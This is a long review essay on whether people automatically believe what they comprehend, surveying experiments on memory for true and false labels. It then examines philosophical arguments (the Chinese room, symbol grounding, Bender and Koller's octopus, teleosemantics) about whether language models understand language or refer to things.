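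A person who believes something should act on it. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, gave people false information about a criminal defendant and asked them to decide on a sentence. Those who had to do another task while reading used the false information in their decisions. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a college student. *Belief*, a recent defence of the Spinozan view, argues that people really do believe information they accept under cognitive load, because they use it as a premise in further inferences.

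These decisions are better evidence of belief than memory for labels is. But a distracted reader might lose track of which details are false and assume that most of what she read about a crime is true. She would then give the same sentence without having believed every detail as she read it.

### Falsehoods worth remembering

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing, because a twyrin could still be anything else. Learning that a claim is false is more informative for many claims in ordinary life. If it is false that George owns a television, he is unusual and perhaps bookish. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suggested that people can store what follows from such a claim being false, without storing the claim itself and tagging it as false.

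Twenty students saw a series of faces, each with a statement about the person and a label marking it true or false. Half of the 48 statements were informative if false, such as "this person owns a television". The other half were not, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". When the false version was uninformative, interruption impaired memory for falsity but not for truth, as in the Hopi experiment. When it was informative, interruption did not affect memory for truth and falsity differently. The contrast between the two kinds of statement was significant (p = 0.005), though the sample was small.

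The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who defends a strong version of the Spinozan view, objects in *Thinking is Believing* (2014) that people can't tell whether a claim would be informative if false without first considering it. If they believe only the uninformative claims on first hearing, they would have to know in advance which kind was coming. If they can consider every claim neutrally, it is odd that they would then mark as true only those that would be uninformative if false. Mandelbaum's own explanation is that students thought longer about someone with no television than about someone who doesn't drink tea at breakfast, and so remembered the label better.

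This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the Hopi experiment. If memory for a label depends on how long people think about it, students could forget that a twyrin isn't a doctor simply because the claim is dull. Their mistakes would show little about whether they had believed that a twyrin is a doctor.

Hasson and colleagues' other experiment tested people closer to the moment of comprehension. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best". Immediately afterwards, they decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. People recognise a word faster if something has just brought it to mind. On average, students recognised such words in 626 milliseconds when the statement was labelled true, 721 when it was labelled false, and 698 when they didn't yet know whether it was true. If they had automatically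 believed the unlabelled statements, they should have been about as fast as with the true ones.

A Spinozan could reply that the label "true" strengthens a belief that is already there. The experiment didn't include unrelated statements for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 698 milliseconds is faster than normal. The result still counts against the idea that people treat an unlabelled claim exactly like one they know to be true.

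### Memory without the guesses

In most of these experiments, the researchers counted correct answers, which can come from guessing. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people claims about made-up products, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives." Most claims came with a green badge for "true" or a red badge for "false". One group saw 36 green badges and 12 red, and the other saw the reverse.

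Suppose a claim had a green badge. In a slightly simplified form, the model gives the chance that a person later calls it "true" as

P("true") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·g.

Here D is the chance that she recognises the claim, and d is the chance that she then remembers its badge. If she recognises the claim but doesn't remember the badge, she guesses "true" with probability a. If she doesn't recognise the claim, she guesses "true" with probability g. For the group that saw mostly green badges, the estimates were D = 0.53, d = 0.62, a ≈ 0.38 and g ≈ 0.14. The formula then gives about 0.47, of which about 0.14 comes from guessing.

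If people tag only falsehoods, they should remember red badges better than green ones, but neither group showed a significant difference. In the group that saw mostly green badges, d was 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false". In the other group, it was 0.61 for "true" and 0.57 for "false". Nadarevic and Bell had chosen the sample size to detect a difference of 0.15 and had registered their analysis in advance.

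People's guesses did change. When they recognised a claim and thought it had carried a badge but couldn't remember which, they guessed "true" 66% of the time if they had seen mostly green badges and 26% of the time if they had seen mostly red ones. So people have no fixed tendency to treat a claim as true when they have forgotten which badge it carried.

Nadarevic and Bell didn't interrupt anyone, however, so their experiment tests how people store labels, not what they believe in the first moment. Nadarevic and Erdfelder did add a distracting task in earlier experiments, and reported in 2019 that it impaired memory for "true" labels, which shouldn't happen if the Spinozan view is right. In most of their experiments, people remembered "true" and "false" labels equally well. One exception involved Hopi sentences, where people remembered "true" better. Nadarevic and Bell think people may tag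 whatever is worth remembering, which would answer Mandelbaum's question about why informativeness should matter.

The evidence is mixed. In *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), people read descriptions of events that contained sentences labelled true or false. They recalled the true ones better and more often mistook false ones for true, which partly supports the Spinozan view.

### Claims that are hard to believe

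Students also had no reason to doubt claims about invented Hopi words, such as that a twyrin is a doctor, whereas most claims in real life are at least somewhat plausible or implausible. On Gilbert's account, this difference shouldn't matter at first, because people accept a claim before they assess it.

*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered repeat of the Hopi experiment that varied how plausible the statements were. Gilbert's bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to encode as false from the start. An earlier conference report, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), describes the same reversal with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook more false statements for true ones than true statements for false ones, and they did the opposite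 when the statements were implausible.

A defender of Gilbert's account could say that people do accept an implausible statement but reject it before the tone can interfere. Vorms and colleagues argue that they can rule out explanations of their result that are compatible with his account. And if people could reject a statement that quickly and easily, briefly believing it first would matter much less than Gilbert's experiments suggest.

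Guessing is a more serious problem, because someone who has forgotten the label on an implausible statement will sensibly guess that it was false. Nadarevic and Bell say that research on plausibility and memory for truth has given mixed results. But the possibility of guessing does little to help the Spinozan view, because if guesswork partly explains the reversal, it could also partly explain the original Hopi result.

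If people automatically believe what they read, a distracted person who sees a false claim only in a correction should sometimes end up believing it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports an experiment in which people who read a correction of an unfamiliar claim while doing another task believed the claim no more than people who had never seen it. Without the other task, reading the correction made people believe the claim less. The experiment measured belief after a delay, so it can't rule out that people believed the claim briefly.

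### Mandelbaum's wider case

Mandelbaum goes further than Gilbert, arguing that people can't help believing any proposition that comes to mind, even one they have merely imagined. He uses "belief" to mean a state that people draw conclusions from and that combines with their desires to produce behaviour, whether or not they would consciously endorse it.

His best evidence comes from studies of false feedback. In one, people read 25 pairs of suicide notes and had to pick the real one in each pair. The experimenters told some people they had got, say, 24 right and others that they had got 7 right. Even after the experimenters revealed that the scores were made up, people given high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and people given low scores thought they were worse.

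Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff warned people *before* the task that the feedback would be bogus, and it still affected how they judged their ability. This suggests that the earlier result doesn't only show that beliefs are hard to give up. Mandelbaum thinks it also rules out the milder explanation that people accept what they are told as a rule of thumb, because people can usually set a rule of thumb aside when they know it doesn't apply.

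The warning experiment is hard to explain on the Cartesian view, but it doesn't show that people believed the feedback. A person who keeps seeing feedback that she is right may feel successful, or think of reasons she would be good at judging such notes. Either could affect her view of herself even if she never believes any of the scores.

Mandelbaum also cites personality questionnaires. People who tend to answer "yes" to everything respond faster than those who tend to answer "no", and people say "yes" more often when they have to listen for piano notes in background music while answering. This suggests that agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing, but people may not believe the answers they give in a hurry.

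The most natural objection is that we can think of absurd things without believing them, such as Mandelbaum's example that dogs are made out of paper. He replies that people are often wrong about what they believe, because they work it out from their own behaviour instead of observing it directly. *Biased by our imaginings* raises a further problem. Calling a state a belief is supposed to help explain what it does, and this benefit seems to disappear if "belief" loses its usual meaning.

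This seems right. Someone who believes that her dog is made of paper should want to keep it out of the rain. If the supposed belief is too brief or weak to have any such effect, it is hard to see how it differs from what a Cartesian would call having a thought without believing it.

### Looking for "unbelieving" in the brain

If people believe by default, thinking about something without believing it should take extra work. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, used fMRI to look for signs of that extra work. Seventy people played a version of the shell game, in which players track where a hidden object might be. The researchers led them to believe, for example, that a dog was in the upper right corner, to want it there because they would get a reward, or merely to think about it being there.

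The right inferior frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain, was more active when people thought about a location without believing that the dog was there. This was true whether or not they wanted the dog to be there. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that the activity reflects inhibition that stops the thought from becoming a belief.

This supports one prediction of the Spinozan view, but a Cartesian could predict it too. A player who thinks about the upper right corner without believing that the dog is there still has to keep this possibility separate from what she takes to be true, and that may need some control. The inferior frontal gyrus is also active in many other tasks, and fMRI is too slow to show whether a belief came first and inhibition followed a fraction of a second later.

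### Other people's false beliefs

Modelling the speaker often means thinking about claims one knows are false. If Ben has the key in his pocket and Ana thinks it is in the drawer, Ben has to represent her belief without sharing it. If thoughts easily turn into beliefs, thinking about Ana's belief might affect where Ben looks. Mandelbaum's theory doesn't strictly require this, because Ben's whole thought is that Ana believes the key is in the drawer, which is true.

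Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) tested for such an influence in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, using a trough of sand about 90 centimetres long. Two people watched an experimenter bury a ball. The experimenter then moved it, for example from the 80-centimetre mark to the 30-centimetre mark. In some trials, one of the two was out of the room and didn't know about the move. The other person, who had seen the move, then had to mark where the ball was.

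The first experiment included 34 of these informed participants. The participants pointed about 1.1 centimetres closer to the old location when the other person had a false belief than when both people knew the truth. But this happened only when the experimenter had first asked them the colour of the other person's glove. The difference disappeared when the experimenter asked which hand the glove was on, although Samuel and colleagues had expected that question to strengthen the effect. A second experiment, with 34 new participants and no such questions, found a difference of 1.0 centimetre. Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 1% of the trough's length.

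The researchers then ran a larger experiment as a registered report, meaning that a journal had approved the plan before they collected the data. The ball moved behind a curtain, so the 64 participants knew that it had moved but not where. The other person's belief should have had more influence because the participants did not know the ball's location themselves. But participants searched slightly farther from the old location when the other person believed that the ball was still there (31.4 centimetres away, against 28.3 when neither person knew where it was). The difference was not significant. The data were about three and a half times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, short of the factor of six that the researchers had set in advance.

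Samuel and colleagues conclude that adults probably keep other people's beliefs separate from their own. They note that the third experiment differed from the first two in ways that might matter. Participants only heard that the ball had moved, and some may have doubted it. They were also guessing where to look, and another person's belief might influence a guess less than it influences a search based on knowledge. But two other research groups found no such influence in online versions of the task, except after participants had practised taking the other person's perspective. So Ben can probably keep track of Ana's mistake without much risk of looking in the drawer himself.

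### Trust by default

The experiments don't establish that people believe every claim they understand, because the original effect depends heavily on what the claims are about and how researchers treat guessing. The results also don't rule out every form of the Spinozan view, since most of the tests so far could miss a belief that lasts a fraction of a second. But the shorter and weaker that belief is, the less it supports the idea that understanding a message puts it into someone's picture of reality.

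A weaker hypothesis is that people trust what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. This would be a psychological counterpart of the entitlement Burge defends, to accept intelligible messages. It explains why students who had lost track of a label might take a claim about twyrins to be true, since they had no reason to doubt it. It also fits Vorms and colleagues' finding about implausible statements, and Nadarevic and Bell's finding that participants guessed according to how many false claims they had seen.

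*The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* reports experiments in which people believed a claim more after someone asserted it than before. They may have taken the assertion as a sign that at least one other person believed the claim. They may also have been impressed that the speaker was willing to take responsibility for it.

A single rule can produce both acceptance and rejection. In the Bayesian example, Ana's word raised Ben's probability that the key was in the drawer from 0.2 to 0.82. Suppose she says instead that there is a heron in the drawer, and that Ben's probability for this was 0.001 before she spoke. If he trusts her as much as before, it rises only to about 0.02.

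Default trust doesn't easily explain why bogus feedback affects people who know it is bogus. Some information seems to influence judgement even when people have good reason to ignore it. Researchers could learn more by measuring what people do in the first second after they understand a claim, before they have time to forget or guess its label.

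## Thought experiments about machines that have only text

The people in these experiments knew about doctors, jam and hidden balls from years of seeing and handling things. A machine that learns only from text has no such experience, and several thought experiments try to show that it therefore can't understand what it reads. The best known is older than language models and is aimed at computer programs in general.

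### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, though the story never says so, because the program had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

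Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes that come in. He doesn't know that the batches contain the restaurant information, a story and some questions about it. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story involves a hamburger.

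The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* presents this as an argument against *strong AI*, the view that running the right program is enough for understanding:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

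Searle accepts that machines can understand, since he thinks brains are machines, but he denies that any machine understands solely because of the program it runs.

The *systems reply* accepts that the man in the room understands nothing, but denies that he is what runs the program. He is one part of a system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system might understand Chinese. On this view, the mistake in premise 2 is to treat a part as the whole.

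Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. But this reply assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve them. David Cole adds that if someone asks in Chinese "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer won't describe Searle's breakfast, so if anyone in his head understands the question, it is someone other than Searle.

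Searle also objects, rightly, that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and that whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing understands Chinese, but it gives no reason to think that something does.

Defenders of the *robot reply* accept both premises but deny that the problem extends to a computer with a camera and arms. Searle says this already gives up strong AI, because it adds causal links with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. On his view, the sensors supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. Jerry Fodor replied that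 a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every other kind would fail.

According to the *brain-simulator reply*, premise 2 is false of a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, because if that program doesn't produce understanding, it is hard to see how the brain does. Searle imagines carrying out the simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves by following rules, and says that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as simulating lactation produces no milk.

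The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument has now changed. Because Searle is only turning taps, his own ignorance no longer matters much, and the argument depends on our sense that waterworks can't understand anything. But if we enlarged a brain enough to walk around in it, we would see only squirts of chemicals, and that wouldn't look like understanding either.

Searle's argument applies to language models too, because a person could in principle do all of a network's arithmetic with pencil and paper. For a model with a trillion weights, this would take roughly two trillion operations per token. At one operation a second, the person would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single token, such as "drawer".

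Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that Searle's room gets its appeal from an outdated image of how machines work. Searle's rulebook is fixed in advance, and its symbols are related only by the rules. Training a network produces internal states whose relations can reflect relations among things in the world. Kim doesn't claim that this difference refutes Searle, but it does make the man's ignorance less informative, since he would see only columns of numbers whether or not they encoded the layout of a restaurant.

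### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who interpret its output. He gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols the person doesn't know, so they never reach anything they understand.

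Learning Chinese as a *second* language from the dictionary alone would be very hard but perhaps not impossible. People have deciphered ancient scripts, helped by already having a language and knowing a good deal about what people write about. Learning Chinese as a *first* language this way seems impossible to Harnad, who thinks a machine that has only symbols is in this position.

He proposes to ground some words directly in perception. A system would first form internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from everything else and attach the word "horse" to whatever detects those features. Once it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from a definition before it has seen a zebra.

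So only some words need grounding. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) finds that about a tenth of the words in a dictionary are enough to define all the others, and that even smaller sets can do this.

Harnad's criticism applies to systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that his criticism is narrower than Searle's, which also covers neural networks. Harnad wanted a neural network to learn what horses have in common, but his network would receive input from sensors, while a network that learns only from text receives only symbols. Such a network can learn much more from a large body of text than from a dictionary, including what people usually do with keys, but Harnad's question about what connects this to actual keys remains.

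### The octopus

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply a distinction between form and meaning to language models. They define *form* as the observable side of language, such as sounds, marks or bytes. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and communicative intents, made up of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents usually concern things outside language. Someone who says "Open the window," for example, wants the window opened. A language model's training text contains many examples of e but none of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn how the two are related.

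In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can't build one, but it may get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!" because A will read meaning into the reply. Then A writes that an angry bear is chasing her and that she needs a way to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

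This definition of meaning is close to Grice's, and it implies that understanding consists largely of modelling the speaker. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a speaker means by a sentence on some occasion from the standing meaning of the words. When Ben reads an unsigned slip of paper and finds the key, he relies mainly on the standing meaning. A machine might therefore grasp one kind of meaning better than the other.

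Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were of no practical use. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", which it couldn't do reliably. They argued that no model would be able to learn to do this from text alone.

This second prediction failed almost at once. In its developers' tests in 2020, GPT-3, a larger model that also learned from text alone, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included worked examples. Current models do far harder mathematics. They also give sensible advice about bears and can find faults in the design of a catapult.

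These successes count against the claim that a system without meaning will eventually be exposed when the conversation turns to something new and practical. They don't refute the argument of principle, because every correct answer to A is still form. "Eight" is a word, and a good adviser's advice about the bear would also consist of words. The definition of meaning doesn't rule out a system learning to produce them.

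So Bender and Koller must say whether a machine has to grasp meaning to give good answers. If it doesn't, their argument still holds but no longer implies that machines will fail at any task. If it does, current models seem to grasp some meaning. These models don't show that text alone is enough to learn it, though, since most have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers.

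The comparison with the octopus is also unfair in that the octopus had heard only two people, who may never have mentioned a bear, while a language model has read many accounts of bears. An octopus that had listened in on every cable in the world might have saved A's life. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that they knew of no definitive reason why future models couldn't understand language.

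### Words and coloured dots

The usual reply to Bender and Koller is that text carries information about the world. People write "the man rode the horse" more often than "the horse rode the man" because men ride horses. Patterns in text partly reflect patterns in what people write about, so a system that predicts text very well may need to model the world that produced it.

Benzon (2023), in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, offers a variant of the thought experiment that seems to count against this. Each English word gets its own colour, so every text becomes a row of coloured dots. A network could learn to predict the next dot just as it predicts the next word. Benzon says the system would contain only dots, not meaning, though we could read its output as fluent prose if someone turned the dots back into words.

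But changing words to dots loses no information. The dots for "the man rode the horse" still appear more often than the dots for "the horse rode the man". Software already converts text into numbers before a language model processes it, so the model works with something like dots anyway. If text contains information about the world, the dots contain it too. They look meaningless to us because we don't know the code, just as Chinese looks meaningless to Searle.

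One reader of Benzon's essay imagined giving everything ever written in English to an alien civilisation broadly like ours that knew no English. The reader expected them to eventually work out most of the language and learn many facts about our world. Benzon replied that text preserves the relations among words but not their "adhesion", meaning what links them to things. The reader answered that such links can be indirect. People can talk sensibly about the Higgs boson without having detected one, because what they say depends, through other people, on how the experiments turned out.

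As the reader says, text contains a great deal of information about the world. But the people in the example are learning a second language. They already know about hunger, rain and falling objects, so they can look for words used in the ways they would expect for those things. A language model starts with random weights, so it is in the harder of Harnad's two positions, learning a first language.

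We also don't know how much a system needs to model to predict well. After Ana's message, a record of where the key is would help a network predict "drawer", but in easy cases it could just repeat the last place mentioned. We have to look inside a network to find out which it does. Even a perfect record might show only that one dot is now inside another, and theories of reference differ on whether that could be a record of a key in a drawer.

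### What a perfect learner could recover

Bender and Koller also asked whether a system could learn what computer programs do by reading code that it never sees run. But code often contains tests, such as "assert x == 3", which states that x has the value 3, and programmers usually expect their tests to pass. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a system could learn from such statements if it could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

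They first assume that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as 2 + 6 does in arithmetic. The learner can then list all possible strings in a fixed order, ask of each in turn whether it has the same value as 2 + 6, and note the position of the first one that does. If "8" is the first match for 2 + 6, it will also be the first match for 4 + 4, so both expressions get the same position number. The learner can therefore find out which expressions are equal after a finite number of questions.

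The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose programs compare numbers with a hidden limit M, which may be any whole number or infinite. The learner can ask whether 10 is below M, then 1,000, then a million. If every answer is yes, it can't tell whether M is infinite or just larger than any number it has tried, so no finite set of questions will let it predict the result for every number.

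Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller, though they make no strong claims about natural language. But the proof doesn't show that text is the problem, because a learner who could run the program on one number at a time would get the same answers and face the same difficulty.

The positive result is also limited, because the learner finds out that 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 are equal but not what their value is. If we swapped the values of all the expressions for other things, one for one, the learner's numbers would stay the same.

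Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned to sentences. One sentence *entails* another if the second is true whenever the first is. They began with imaginary speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the kitchen drawer or on the kitchen table, and speakers know which. They can say only "It's in the drawer" (x), "It's in the kitchen" (y) or "It's on the table" (z). Wherever the key is, two of these are true, so a speaker says each of those two half the time. The probabilities of some pairs of sentences are then:

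- x followed by x: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8
- x followed by y: 1/8
- y followed by y: 1/4
- y followed by x: 1/8

After saying x, a speaker is as likely to say y as to repeat x, because y is true whenever x is. But if she has just said y, she is less likely to say x than to repeat y, because the key might be on the table. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). Anyone who knew the probabilities could therefore work out the entailments without knowing what a drawer is.

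Real people try to be informative and brief. For speakers who balance these two aims, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Repeating y adds no information, so the right-hand side shows how unlikely people are to say y when it tells the hearer nothing new. If they are exactly that unlikely to say y after x, then x must already have told the hearer that y is true.

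The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities perfectly and that speakers never gain anything by being redundant. Estimating the probabilities for four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10 million times as many.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the idea on real language models. A similar test detected entailment well above chance across many models and sets of sentences, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. They traced the reversal to the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. People do say things that follow from what they have just said, for example when they explain something or draw a conclusion.

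This is fairly good evidence that real models pick up some relations of meaning from text, though the theory of how they do it was partly wrong. The 2022 paper also makes the reply to Bender and Koller more precise. In its model, each text comes from a writer whose beliefs the language model never sees. The language model can better predict how a text will continue if it infers what sort of writer produced it. "We swung our swords" is more likely to come from a Viking hero in a poem than from someone reviewing a coffee maker. So the intents that Bender and Koller say are missing from the data do affect it.

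### Images, tools and action

Many current systems learn from images and actions as well as text. Van Duijn and colleagues use a definition in which an agent acts, observes the effects and uses them to adapt what it does next. Whether this solves the grounding problem depends on whose version of the problem we mean.

Adding images would not change Searle's argument. An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, which he would compare to more Chinese symbols, and the network is still running a program. But signals from the eye also reach the brain as patterns of nerve firing, and no single neuron can see a hamburger. If coded input were the problem, people couldn't understand anything either. Searle avoids this conclusion by saying that brains have special causal powers. His objection is therefore to programs, and it would apply equally to a machine that had never processed text.

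In Harnad's view, images supply much of what a machine with only text lacks. A network that learns to pick out horses in photographs and connects this with the word "horse" is doing roughly what he proposed. It wouldn't need a picture for every word, since it could learn many of the others from text. Harnad did warn against treating the problem as just attaching a camera to a finished symbol system, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the right objects. A network that learns from images and text together has to learn at least some of this.

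Bender and Koller's argument of principle is about training on form alone. They allow that other data might help a system learn meaning if the data reflect what speakers intend. A photograph of a drawer doesn't show what Ana wants Ben to do. People's ratings of a chatbot's answers are more useful, because they show whether the system gave people what they were asking for.

Acting also gives a system evidence that doesn't depend on what people have written. If it writes a program and runs it, the program may crash even though textbooks suggest it should work. The error message is text, but the system has learned something about the program itself. Likewise, a robot that opens a drawer and finds no key has learned something about the drawer.

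Training a machine on more than text largely addresses the practical worry that it can't connect words with things. It doesn't explain why such a connection should make the machine's states *about* those things. The same question arises for people, whose eyes and hands are connected to their brains by ordinary physical causes.

Researchers were divided on these questions in 2022. In May and June, before the release of ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language technology for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* About 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". For models that also learn from things like images or a robot's sensors, 67% agreed. "Non-trivial" is a broad term, so someone who accepted only that models can learn entailments might have agreed. Only 36%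 thought that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well such a model understands language.

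## What makes a state about the world, and whether language models meet the conditions

Suppose a language model outputs the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness in 1931, while Giuseppe Peano is famous for his axioms for arithmetic. The sentence is a mistake about Peano only if its first word refers to him, and theories of reference disagree about whether it does when a machine produces it.

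Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two other ways the sentence might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look just like it. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read one short, inaccurate article about Peano, sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants haven't said anything about anyone. A theory of aboutness should explain this difference, and we can then ask whether a language model is more like Luke or the ants.

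A language model's words might be about Peano, and so might its internal activity. A photocopy of Luke's message still refers to Peano, though nothing inside the photocopier is about him. So a theory can imply that a model's words refer without implying that the model has any picture of the world. To share someone's picture of the world, the model would need internal states that are about things too.

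### Carrying information

On the simplest theories, a state is about something because it carries information about it, as a thermometer's reading carries information about the temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the condition that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981. Given certain background conditions, a state S carries the information that p if and only if

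P(p | S) = 1.

A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button if, when the wiring works, it rings only when someone presses the button. Some later philosophers require only that a signal make what it indicates more probable.

A network's internal activity can carry information about Peano indirectly. Peano affected what people wrote, their writing affected the network's weights, and the weights affect how the network responds to his name. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on equally indirect links. By the weaker condition, the model's state probably carries information about Peano. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models in general meet the informational condition, citing experiments in which small classifiers extract facts from a network's internal activity.

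Dretske's stricter condition makes error hard to explain. If S never occurs unless p is true, S can't be a mistake. Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about while the system was learning, so it can occur wrongly afterwards. This might work for an animal that learns in favourable conditions, but it works less well for a language model, whose training text contains falsehoods throughout. There may therefore be no stage of training at which a state occurred only when the matching claim was true.

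Carrying information is also too common to be enough to make a state about something. Smoke carries information about fire without being about it. The model's activity carries information about Peano, but also about the people who wrote about him and the letters they typed. Most philosophers therefore add that the system must use the state because of the information it carries, or that the state must have the function of carrying that information.

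### Functions that come from selection

A heart's function is to pump blood, so a heart that doesn't pump has failed. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that hearts have this function because earlier hearts that pumped helped animals survive and reproduce. *Teleosemantics* explains errors in representation in the same way. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, because evolution favoured animals whose neurons did so. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

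In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this approach to language models. They argue that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have kept it because carrying that information was useful.

Training a model to predict text seems to select for matching the text rather than for being right about the world. If Luke's article is in the training data, predicting the word "incomplete" after "Peano proved that arithmetic is" counts as a success, whether or not Peano proved it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training solves this problem. When people rank a chatbot's answers partly by whether they are true, training favours internal states that help produce true answers. Those states then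 have the function of carrying information about the world. If the chatbot still answers that Peano proved incompleteness, a state has failed to perform its function, and the answer is an error about Peano.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough to give a model states about the world. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because doing so helps it predict the next move.

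Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to distinguish this kind of reference from having senses. In it, brain implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do over their lifetimes, and a network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds. Its state for "football" would be richly linked to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But the network would still only be predicting recordings, much as a language model predicts text, so its senses alone would not make its states refer to footballs. They see more promising cases in recent robots, whose training favours states that help them act successfully on real objects.

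One objection is that the states' real function may be to please raters, who reward answers they think are true. If they all believed that Peano proved incompleteness, training would favour that answer. But a teacher with false beliefs also rewards false answers, and her pupils' thoughts are still about Peano. Some current training also uses automatic checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

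Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a harder problem for the view that language models refer only after training on human feedback. Suppose a model already works so well that this training changes none of its weights. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, but on this view only the chatbot understands language. If people copy both models, only some of the identical copies will understand anything. A defender can reply that history sometimes makes such a difference, as when a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money. But aboutness is meant to help explain what a system does, and the two models do the same things.

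*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) applies theories like Millikan's to words instead of mental states. People keep using the word "Peano" because it lets them talk about Peano, so on such a theory the word can have that function even when a machine produces it. Grindrod also uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of naming practices. Grindrod argues that a model's outputs can have meaning because they depend on a language that already exists, even if the model has no mental intentionality.

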